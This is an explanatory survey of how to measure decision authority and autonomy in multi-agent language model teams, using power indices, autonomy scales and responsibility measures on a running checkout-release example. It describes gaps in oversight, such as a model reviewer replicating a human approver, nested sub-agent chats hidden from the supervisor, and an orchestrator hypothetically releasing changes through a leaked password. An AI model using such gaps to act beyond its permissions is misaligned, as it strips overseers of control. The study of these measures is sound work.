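# Measuring joint decision authority in multi-agent language model systems

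## What it means for a team of agents to hold decision authority

A multi-agent language model system is a group of programs, each running a large language model, that work on one task by dividing it up, exchanging messages and checking one another's output. Organisations use these systems to write software, handle customer enquiries and do research, and some let them act with little human approval. Joint decision authority is the group's power to make decisions and have them carried out. Measuring it means finding out what the group can decide without a person, how its members share that power, and which member made a particular decision.

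Suppose an online retailer uses language model programs to maintain its checkout page. When a manager asks for a fix, one program plans the work, hands part of the coding to another, and submits the finished pieces as a proposed change to the live site. The proposal goes to two reviewers, a language model and a staff engineer, and the change goes live as soon as either approves it. Only the planning program can submit a change, and a refusal from one reviewer does not cancel an approval from the other.

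### The members and what they may do

The planning program, the coding program and the model reviewer are all agents. An agent here is a language model running in software that lets it take actions, such as calling tools or writing files, over several steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, exclude fixed pipelines, in which a script calls a model at set points, as does the definition used here. If a script asked a model to score each change and released every change that scored above eight, the model would therefore not be an agent, even though its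 score would decide the release.

A team is two or more agents working on one task, with or without people among the members. The orchestrator divides the task and directs the other agents, and a worker carries out one of the parts. The four members of the checkout team are an orchestrator, a worker, a model reviewer and an engineer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a model that criticises its own drafts as a single agent, because it still makes all its decisions in one loop. The model reviewer therefore counts as another member only if it runs separately from the orchestrator.

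In computer security, a participant that holds powers of its own is called a principal. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring authority in agent systems, defines a principal as an entity that receives authorisations and to which an observer can attribute their use. A principal may be a person or a model. The two reviewers are separate principals as long as each signs its own approvals. If the model reviewer used the engineer's login, nobody could tell their decisions apart afterwards.

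Decision authority is the power, under a system's rules, to settle a matter and have the decision carried out. No member of the checkout team holds this authority alone over the live site. The orchestrator may submit a change and the reviewers may approve it, but Chen and colleagues would treat both acts as contributions to the result that matters, the change going live.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system makes and carries out decisions without a person's involvement. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a study of supply chain systems, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. The checkout team has the same authority every day, but its autonomy depends on whether a person or the model reviewer reaches the proposal first. When the model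 reviewer approves, no person has taken part since the manager's request. That request does not by itself make the team less autonomous, at least according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), which allows agents to receive goals from outside as long as they still make most of the decisions.

To find out what happened on a given day, an investigator would read the trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run of the team.

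### Capacity, exercise and responsibility

Suppose the model reviewer approves a change within seconds. The engineer opens the proposal an hour later and finds the change already live. By then the new page has charged some customers twice.

Questions about capacity (what members could bring about), exercise (who in fact determined the outcome) and responsibility (who should answer for it) have different answers here. The orchestrator and either reviewer could together have put the change live, so the engineer is among those who could have approved it. The orchestrator and the model reviewer were the ones who did put it live, and the company should answer to the customers.

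Capacity depends on permissions and access as well as skill. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but must still ask before doing it. Capacity can also exceed what the rules grant. If someone left the password to the live server in a file that the orchestrator can read, the orchestrator could release changes by itself, even if the review rule forbids it. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) likewise distinguish whether an action is permitted from whether it happens, since a permitted request may fail and an unauthorised route may succeed.

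The power to bring something about is also different from the power to prevent it. The engineer and the model reviewer can each help to release a change, but neither can stop one that the other has approved. Only the orchestrator has a veto, since it can decline to submit. The engineer is not a safeguard, because the rule requires only one of the two approvals. If it required both, the engineer could block any release, and the agents could settle nothing about the live site on their own.

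Team members may exercise much less authority than they have the capacity for. Chen and colleagues measure what a configuration makes possible but not how often it happens, and they note, citing Anthropic, that people accept most permission prompts. An engineer who immediately approves everything has a reviewer's full capacity but contributes almost no judgment. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the authority users give agents from whether the agents use it as those users expected.

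The trace does not always show which agent exercised decision authority. If both reviewers had approved the release in the same second, neither approval would have been necessary, because one was enough, and it would be hard to say whose decision the release was. Theorists call a member pivotal if its choice changes the group's decision, given what the others choose. A power index measures how often a member is pivotal across the possible combinations of other members.

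A trace cannot establish who is responsible, because that depends on a rule about who should be held accountable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes giving agents verifiable identities, also proposes recording responsibility separately from authority. Ownership ties an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and permits it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's permission expires when the period ends, but Alice remains its owner.

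Researchers disagree about whether responsibility can move to an agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority, and the recipient may be an AI system. Zheng and colleagues leave accountability with the organisation that delegates, even at the highest level of autonomy in their framework. The second position seems better for the checkout team. The company's procedures could name the model reviewer as responsible for releases, but the reviewer has no money to refund customers, and they would still complain to the company.

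### Rival meanings of authority in a team

Joint decision authority has no agreed definition, and recent studies that use similar terms measure different things. Chen and colleagues ask which groups of principals can bring about a result. Such a group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would leave the rest unable to bring about the result. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, treat authority as the power to reject a worker's output and require the worker to revise it. In their experiment, a Manager agent with this power could send work back at most twice in a run, while the Manager of the comparison team could only comment. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring an order, so the authority depended on how the models respond to instructions. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a simulation of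 18 agents that propose to one another how to allocate their labour. It scores an agent's "decision authority" by how closely its proposals to other agents match what those agents finally do.

These definitions can give different results for the same team. Suppose the model reviewer approves every change it receives and has no way to send one back. It has substantial authority when measured by possible outcomes, because it and the orchestrator together can release anything, but it has none by Agachan and colleagues' test. The matching score, applied to software releases, would assign nearly all the authority to the orchestrator, since every proposal goes through unaltered. Another weakness of that score is that an agent that merely predicted its colleagues' choices well would score as high as one they obeyed.

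Joint decision authority here means the decision authority that a team holds as a whole and how its members share it. Because this definition is tied to a system's rules, an analyst can establish the team's authority before the team acts, then compare it with what the team does. However, the definition leaves out persuasion. An orchestrator that writes very convincing summaries may settle most of the reviewers' decisions for them, but the definition counts this as exercise and not as additional authority.

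### Why the members' autonomy does not add up

The orchestrator cannot release a change to the live site alone, and neither can the model reviewer, but together they can release any change without human involvement. Rating each agent's autonomy and adding up the ratings would miss the pair's control of the site, because each agent is tightly restricted on its own.

A sum can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose that, in a simpler arrangement, the orchestrator releases changes by itself. If the company adds a model reviewer whose approval is compulsory, two agents must agree on every release. If it instead starts a copy of the orchestrator with the same permissions, either one can release changes without the other. Both teams have two agents working without a person, so a sum of ratings would treat them alike, although the reviewer, unlike the copy, may restrain the team.

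Chen and colleagues use "authority separation" for the effect of a compulsory reviewer and "authority replication" for the effect of a copy. They found both in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One setting sends certain actions to the user for approval and another sends them to a model reviewer. Under either setting, the agent cannot complete those actions alone, which is separation. The helper agents that Codex starts inherit the permissions of the agent that started them, which is replication. The checkout team has both. Its orchestrator needs a reviewer, but the model reviewer replicates the engineer's power to approve, so the team can release without a person.

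Even a reviewer whose approval is required restrains a team only if it sometimes disagrees. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate principal, however careless or dependent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents running on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so a reviewer that shares the orchestrator's model may approve the mistakes the orchestrator tends to make. Partly for this reason, they hold that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

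*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) concludes that autonomy no longer belongs to individual agents but is an emergent feature of the network. That goes further than the argument requires, since one can still ask how far a particular agent acts without human approval. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) keeps a separate autonomy profile for each agent but defines it relative to the whole group of people and agents. This lets one ask about individual agents without treating the group's autonomy as the sum of theirs.

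### Common team structures

Kim and colleagues sort teams by who exchanges messages with whom:

- Independent agents work on the task separately, and a further component merges their answers.
- Under central direction, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and collects the results, and the workers do not communicate with one another.
- In an exchange among peers, every agent can send messages to every other, and they work towards a consensus over several rounds of debate.
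- A mixture keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct communication between workers.

The checkout team is centrally directed, with a review at the end. But a map of the messages between agents does not show who decides. Kim and colleagues specify separately how a team combines its members' outputs and whether the orchestrator may override them. In their independent teams, the merging component only concatenates the answers. If it took a majority vote instead, each agent would have a vote, but the map would be the same. Similarly, the two teams that Agachan and colleagues compared had the same roles and communication links, and differed only in whether the Manager's instructions were binding.

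### Kinds of evidence

An audit of the checkout team would list the engineer among those able to release the faulty change, but it would not show that the release happened before the engineer looked. The trace would record the model reviewer's approval, but it might not show that the engineer had the same power. Researchers therefore use several kinds of evidence, each mainly about either who had the power to decide (capacity) or who used it (exercise). To assign responsibility, they also need a rule from law, contract or company policy.

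| Kind of evidence | What an analyst can observe with it | In the checkout team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy scales | How far a design relies on people | Whether a person must act before a release |
| Formal theory | What follows from stated rules and assumptions | How often each reviewer would be pivotal |
| Audits of configured systems | Which combinations of members can bring about a result | The orchestrator with either reviewer |
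| Controlled experiments | What changes when a researcher alters one feature of a team | The effect of requiring both approvals |
| Analysis of execution records | Who did what, and in which order, in one run | The model reviewer's approval and its timing |
| Replayed runs, which restart a recorded task from a chosen step with one action or agent changed | Whether the outcome changes too | Whether the change still goes live if the model reviewer refuses |
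| Observation of systems in use | How often people and agents use the powers they have | The share of releases that the engineer approves |

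## Autonomy scales made for one agent, and what they miss in a team

An autonomy scale ranks AI systems by how much they do without a person. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales, which rank systems by the range of tasks an agent performs, the role it plays towards its user, or the role that remains for the user. They also report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent completes set tasks. The company in the checkout example could run every such test on its agents and still not know whether they need anyone's approval to change the live site.

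### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Under this definition, developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a great deal if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its results.

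Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and does the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps when asked | Direct the work and approve any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
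| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of both and asks for advice | Give feedback and request changes, but not necessarily take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does both and stops only when blocked or when an action needs approval | Approve consequential actions, supply passwords and resolve problems |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does both without help | Read the activity logs and switch the agent off |

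Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between ability and autonomy by imagining one agent, with the same model and tools, at every level handling the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4 it chooses a format itself and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report. Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, as of June 2025.

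In this scheme, a user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. In the checkout team, the manager is the orchestrator's user, and the orchestrator is the coding program's user. If the manager can only read the logs or shut the agents down after making the request, the orchestrator is at level 5. If the coding program writes only the pieces that the orchestrator assigns and leaves all the planning to it, the coding program is at level 1. The team then has agents at both the top and the bottom of the scale. The coding program's low level is not a sign of human control, because its user is a model.

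It is harder to say whether the reviewers are users, since neither made the request. If the engineer counts as a user anyway, a release that the engineer approves is at level 4. A release that the model reviewer approves is at level 5 if only human involvement counts. An analyst applying the scale to a team would do better to assign a level to each kind of decision and note whether a person or a model fills the user's role.

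Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew a certificate whenever an agent's tools or environment changed. Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help developers combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would stall, since each would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit the team.

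In a team, though, an agent's level can change even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the engineer had at first been the only reviewer at the online retailer. Every release would have needed a human reviewer, which corresponds to level 4. When the company added the model reviewer, releases could reach level 5, even though the orchestrator kept the same model, tools and instructions. A certificate for the orchestrator would then have been out of date, so a certification scheme for teams would have to treat a new team member as a change of environment.

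Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to test an agent's level. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it is at level 5. Otherwise the evaluator adds help in stages, first approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches the target. The least help it needs determines its level.

This procedure makes the rating depend on capability again. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would miss the target in the first round and lose its level 5 rating, even though nobody supervises it. Such an agent is the dangerous case for the checkout team, because it can do more harm by releasing changes alone than a competent agent can.

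### Reading autonomy from the source code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate a system without running it, by reading its orchestration code (the software that routes messages between models, tools and people). This is cheaper than a live test and less likely to cause harm, but it cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only in use.

They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems. The ratings cover five attributes. Two of them, actions and environment, concern how much the system could affect. The other three, orchestration, human in the loop and observability, concern how well people can direct and monitor it. Each attribute has three grades, and for most attributes the raters look up a particular setting in the code. For example, AutoGen gives every agent a setting for human input, with the values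 "always", "terminate" and "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a consensus score for each. The table shows in brackets how many applications received each grade. Its last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
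|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Any code the agent writes (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that protects the host machine (2) | Access to the internet and the host machine (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order (2) | Flexible, with a limit on the number of turns (5) | No limit (3) | 0.67 |
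| Human in the loop | Agents always consult a person (2) | Agents consult a person about when to stop (1) | Agents never consult a person (7) | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

Across all the attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement, but they consider the figures for environment, observability and actions too low to call substantial. Actions were hard to rate because developers often add their own tools or a second framework, so raters can't tell everything an agent can do from the AutoGen setting. This matters for decision authority because a single custom tool could let the orchestrator publish to the live site.

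Cihon and colleagues link a further difficulty with teams to AutoGen's nested chats, in which one agent talks to the user while running many sub-agents that never do. A rater will find a person in the loop, but most of the work may happen in exchanges that person does not see. Even the "always" setting does not guarantee human input, because a developer can let the agent continue with an automatic reply after a delay.

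Two systems in the pilot, Dream Team for software development and GraphRAG for answering questions from data, each start one sub-agent that needs a person, while the sub-agents that carry out the work do not need one. The published scoring rules put a mixture of settings in the middle grade, but the consensus scores gave Dream Team the highest grade of autonomy for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. Details of the code may justify these scores, but one grade for a whole team doesn't show which member talks to the person or what that member controls.

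Cihon and colleagues' five attributes leave out interaction between agents, the goals an agent sets, and what happens when an agent fails. The code they would read might also omit the checkout team's most important rule, the number of required approvals. A company would normally set that number on the platform that stores its software, and the orchestration code need not contain it. To find out whether two agents can release a change, an investigator would need to audit the outcomes that the whole configuration permits.

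Code inspection is still useful for comparing many systems quickly and for studying defaults. Most developers in the sample kept AutoGen's standard settings for human oversight. If that holds more widely, a framework's designers partly determine how much autonomy agent teams have when other people build them with that framework.

### A score for initiative and consultation

Cihon and colleagues raise a question that their grades cannot settle: is an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click? Trumpler and colleagues offer one way to answer it, by counting how often agents ask for help as they work. Their Autonomy Score runs from 0 to 1. It combines an agent's initiative rate, the share of its tasks that it created itself, with its consultation rate, the share on which it asked an outside party for information,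 advice or approval:

Autonomy Score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The analyst chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose the orchestrator carries out 20 tasks, creates 18 of them itself and consults someone about 12. Its initiative rate is 0.9 and its consultation rate is 0.6, so with equal weights it scores 0.65. Giving initiative a weight of 0.9 would raise the score to 0.85, while giving consultation that weight would lower it to 0.45. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

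Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a standard supply chain simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer try to keep their costs down. A language model agent ran each company. In each run, the researchers instructed one agent to behave as if its user were an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer, and gave the other three the consultant instructions. Over 240 runs, the agents' scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, and most were near the top. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant.

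The simulated user approved every request automatically, so that consultation would not influence the agents' decisions. This made the counts consistent, but it means the experiment cannot show how much control a real adviser would have had.

Four agents took part in every game, but Trumpler and colleagues calculated a score for each company and not for the group, so the score has not been tested on a team as a whole. They suggest that analysts could aggregate task records to describe a team, but the result would depend on how they did it. Suppose the orchestrator turns the manager's request into ten tasks, does five itself and gives five to the coding program, and neither agent consults anyone. With equal weights, the orchestrator scores 1 and the coding program scores 0.5, because all its tasks came from another agent. The average is 0.75. Scored as a unit, however, the two get 1, because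 together they created all ten tasks and consulted nobody else.

The analyst must also decide who is outside the team. If the orchestrator asks the model reviewer for approval, that counts as a consultation only if the reviewer is not a member. Lassiter and Bent describe a simpler measure, the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in to approve, reverse or correct something. It avoids this problem because a model's approval would not affect it.

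Both measures treat all tasks alike. Suppose the checkout team completes 20 tasks that it devised itself and needs a person only for the last one, putting the change live. Its consultation rate is 5 per cent and its Autonomy Score, with equal weights, is 0.975. The team would look almost fully autonomous even though it could not make the one decision that affects customers.

The formula also omits collaboration, in which members plan or carry out a task together. Trumpler and colleagues include collaboration in their framework but leave its measurement to later work. This gap is serious for teams of peers, which may do most of their work collaboratively.

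### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on human-robot interaction approaches autonomy from the supervisor's side. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the user must spend on it before it can be left alone again. The share of the user's time that one robot takes up is the interaction effort divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

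fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort = (neglect time ÷ interaction effort) + 1

If an agent works unattended for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, fan-out is 45 ÷ 5 + 1, or 10. In a 50-minute cycle, the supervisor can give 5 minutes to each of 10 agents and return to the first just as it needs attention again.

The added 1 depends on whether the agent keeps working while it has the supervisor's attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide activity time, which is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, by interaction time. A car moves while its driver steers, so its activity time includes the interaction. An agent that also kept working during the interaction would be active for all 50 minutes, and its fan-out would again be 10. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, and an agent that likewise stopped during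 the five minutes of attention would be active for only 45 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 9.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing simulated robots at random and timing how long each could run alone. This overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, because users stepped in early when they saw it heading for a dead end or did not trust it to solve a problem. The researchers therefore switched to activity time. To measure fan-out, they gave each user more robots than anyone could manage and counted, at regular intervals, how many were making progress. For deployed language model agents, an investigator could instead start from records of how long the agents work between human interventions.

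Interaction time probably also grows with the number of robots. The supervisor has to notice which one needs help, recall what it was doing, work out a solution and give the command. If supervising ten agents raised the attention each one needs from five minutes to nine, fan-out would fall to 45 ÷ 9 + 1, or 6.

The calculation also assumes that the robots do not depend on one another. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption, and *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) describes independent robots as the simplest case. Even independent robots may have to wait when several need help at once. When agents rely on one another's work, one agent's stoppage can also change the others' neglect time.

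Suppose ten agents each run into problems that need a person, at random but about once every 45 minutes of work, and each problem takes five minutes to resolve. One of the ten will stop about every four and a half minutes. The other nine carry on if their jobs are separate, but all ten wait if each needs the others' output. In that case the group works for about four and a half minutes and then waits for five, so it is idle more than half the time. One supervisor could not keep ten interdependent agents working, although the formula gives a fan-out of 10.

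Dependence can also make fan-out look better than it is. The coding program sends its questions to the orchestrator, so the manager may never see them. With more workers, the manager might appear to supervise dozens of agents while talking to only one. A worker that builds on another worker's faulty code would also seem to be making progress. Olsen and Goodrich recognise a similar problem with a single robot, which may approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end.

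Fan-out measures how much attention agents need, not what they can decide. Ten agents that can change the live site and ten that can only write drafts may need the same amount of supervision.

### Why a time horizon does not measure authority

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not regard them as robust.

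Task length measures capability rather than autonomy, although Cihon and colleagues include a set of METR task levels from 2024 in their comparison of autonomy scales. Those levels run from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of weeks or months. If the company gave the orchestrator a model with a time horizon ten times as long, the orchestrator would still need a reviewer's approval. It could release changes alone with its current model, and the same time horizon, if the company abolished the review rule.

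The hours in METR's figures refer to a person's working time, not to how long an agent works unsupervised. For a team, they are easy to confuse with other kinds of hours. Suppose eight agents work in parallel and finish a job in two hours. Their combined running time is 16 hours, but a skilled person might have needed only ten, because some of the agents duplicated one another's work. Only the ten hours would be comparable with METR's figures.

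An evaluator cannot calculate a team's time horizon from those of its members. Suppose eight agents each succeed half the time at the work they are given, and their failures are independent. If the job has eight parts, one for each agent, and needs all of them, the team succeeds about once in 256 attempts. If all eight attempt the same task and one success is enough, the team fails only about once in 256 attempts, provided that someone can tell which agent succeeded. Agents that share a model tend to fail together, which would bring both success rates closer to one half. An evaluator would therefore have to test the whole team on whole tasks, using its own division of work and rules for combining results.

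## Formal measures of one member's share in a decision

Autonomy scales describe how much a team can do without a person, but not how its members share a decision. Game theorists have measured such shares since the 1950s with power indices, which depend only on the decision rules and so describe each member's capacity to affect the outcome. Computer scientists later defined measures for a single past event, which describe how members exercised that capacity by measuring how much the outcome depended on what each one did.

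In the checkout team, a change goes live if the orchestrator submits it and at least one of the two reviewers approves. To keep the arithmetic simple, the orchestrator's submission can count as an approval. The coding program has no part in the release decision, so every measure of that decision gives it a share of zero.

### Power indices

In game theory, the release rule is a voting game. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) defines such a game as a set of voters and a function v that gives each coalition, meaning any subset of the voters, the value 1 if it can win and 0 if it cannot. In the checkout team, v is 1 for the orchestrator with either or both reviewers, and 0 for every other coalition, including the two reviewers without the orchestrator.

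Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*. It applies to any game in which coalitions have a value, such as the profit they could earn. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine the members entering a room one at a time, in random order. A member's marginal contribution is the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group already there, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. For member i of a team of n:

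φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is i's marginal contribution to S.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, applied this theory to legislatures and committees. In a voting game, a member contributes 1 if its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Shubik index is therefore the share of orders in which the member is pivotal. Three members can arrive in six orders:

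| Order of arrival | Pivotal member |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator, model reviewer, engineer | Model reviewer |
| Orchestrator, engineer, model reviewer | Engineer |
| Model reviewer, orchestrator, engineer | Orchestrator |
| Model reviewer, engineer, orchestrator | Orchestrator |
| Engineer, orchestrator, model reviewer | Orchestrator |
| Engineer, model reviewer, orchestrator | Orchestrator |

The orchestrator is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its index is 2/3. Each reviewer is pivotal in one and has an index of 1/6. The orders are used only for averaging and need not match the order of events. In practice the orchestrator always acts first, but if an analyst counted only the two orders that begin with it, each reviewer would score 1/2 and the orchestrator would score zero, even though no change can go live without it.

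The Banzhaf index ignores order. Banzhaf championed it in 1965, after other researchers had largely forgotten an earlier version by Penrose. It is the share of coalitions of the other members that lose without member i and win with it:

βᵢ = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Each member of the checkout team can join four such coalitions. The orchestrator can join nobody, the model reviewer, the engineer or both, and it turns the last three into winning coalitions, so its index is 3/4. The model reviewer can join nobody, the orchestrator, the engineer or both. It changes the outcome only when it joins only the orchestrator, because the engineer cannot release anything without the orchestrator, and the orchestrator and the engineer together do not need the model reviewer. Its index is 1/4, and so is the engineer's.

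Each Banzhaf figure is the probability that a member's choice would decide the outcome if every other member were equally likely to approve or refuse. The three figures add up to 5/4, so they are not shares of a whole. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The choice of index can matter when a company changes its rules. If the retailer required both reviewers to approve, all three members would have a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/4. The engineer would gain a veto, but the engineer's Banzhaf index would not change. The engineer's choice can change the outcome when the model reviewer refuses under the old rule, and when the model reviewer approves under the new one. The Banzhaf index is calculated as if refusal and approval were equally likely. A company that wants to know whether the engineer can stop a release should therefore check for a veto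 directly.

Both indices become laborious to compute for large teams, because the number of coalitions doubles with every new member. When one group is nested inside another, analysts can often save work by multiplying a member's index within its group by the group's own index. Suppose the model reviewer is a panel of three models that decide by majority. Each model is pivotal within the panel half the time, and the panel's own index is 1/4, so each model's index for the release is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

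Randolph and colleagues show that this shortcut relies on balance, meaning that a coalition wins exactly when the voters outside it would lose. A three-model panel that must be unanimous is not balanced, because neither two of its models nor the remaining one can approve a change. It approves in only one of the eight combinations of its models' votes. The engineer is pivotal whenever the orchestrator submits and the panel does not approve, which gives an index of 1/2 × 7/8, or 7/16. Treating the panel as a single reviewer would give 1/4. Randolph and colleagues propose an extended index that corrects for this by counting the winning and losing coalitions inside each group.

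### How much one outcome depended on each member

The power indices are the same every day, whoever actually approves a change. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how close a participant's choice was to being decisive on a particular occasion. They begin with elections. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of them could have done so alone, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause the victory. Their definition therefore allows other people's choices to change first:

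degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

A participant's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the outcome depended on that participant's choice. After a 6–5 win, k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. After an 11–0 win, five other supporters would have to switch sides first, so each has a degree of 1/6. A participant whose choice did not help cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

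Suppose the orchestrator submits a change and both reviewers approve it at the same time. If the orchestrator had not submitted the change, it would not have gone live, so k is 0 and the orchestrator's degree is 1. If only the model reviewer had refused, the engineer's approval would still have released the change. The model reviewer's choice would have decided the outcome only if the engineer had refused, so k is 1 and the model reviewer's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the engineer 1/2.

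But the engineer had not yet looked at the faulty change when it went live. The release then depended on the orchestrator and the model reviewer, so each has a degree of 1 and the engineer has a degree of 0.

| Measure | What it tells an analyst | Orchestrator | Model reviewer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | How often the member would complete a winning coalition if members joined in random order | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
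| Banzhaf index | In what share of the others' possible combinations the member would be pivotal | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Degree of responsibility, if all three approved | How close the member's choice was to being decisive in this release | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, if the engineer had not acted | The same | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result also depends on timing. Suppose the engineer approves a few seconds after the model reviewer's approval has released the change. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw did not break the bottle, so his degree of responsibility is 0, and so is the engineer's.

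The model reviewer's degree is harder to settle. It is 1 if the analyst may suppose that the engineer approved but the change stayed offline, which the release software would never allow. If the analyst excludes such impossible combinations, the degree is 1/2. Either way, the analyst needs a record of which approval triggered the release.

A program's degree also depends on which outcome the analyst chooses. The coding program has a degree of 0 for the release. But if it wrote the line that charged customers twice, its degree for the double charging is 1, because correct code would have prevented it.

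The degree of responsibility does not establish who should answer for an outcome, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also recognise that the measure can be too coarse, since a sole voter who passes a motion 1–0 has the same degree as each of the hundred voters who pass one 100–99.

### What a member knew and what else it could have done

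A member may have been decisive without having any reason to expect harm. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted. In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

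An analyst can also calculate blame from the beliefs an agent should have had. Suppose the model reviewer thought approving the change had a 2 per cent chance of causing double charging. Its degree of blame is 0.02. But if it should have run a payment test that would have exposed the fault, its degree of blame based on what it should have known is close to 1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting otherwise. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, they argue, people would not normally blame Bob for Tom's death. They compare the action an agent took, a, with an alternative, b:

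blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(cost of b − cost of a, 0)] ÷ N

Here δ is the agent's estimate of how much more likely a made the outcome than b would have, or 0 if a did not make it more likely. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less an alternative's higher cost excuses the agent. The analyst computes the result for every alternative b and takes the highest.

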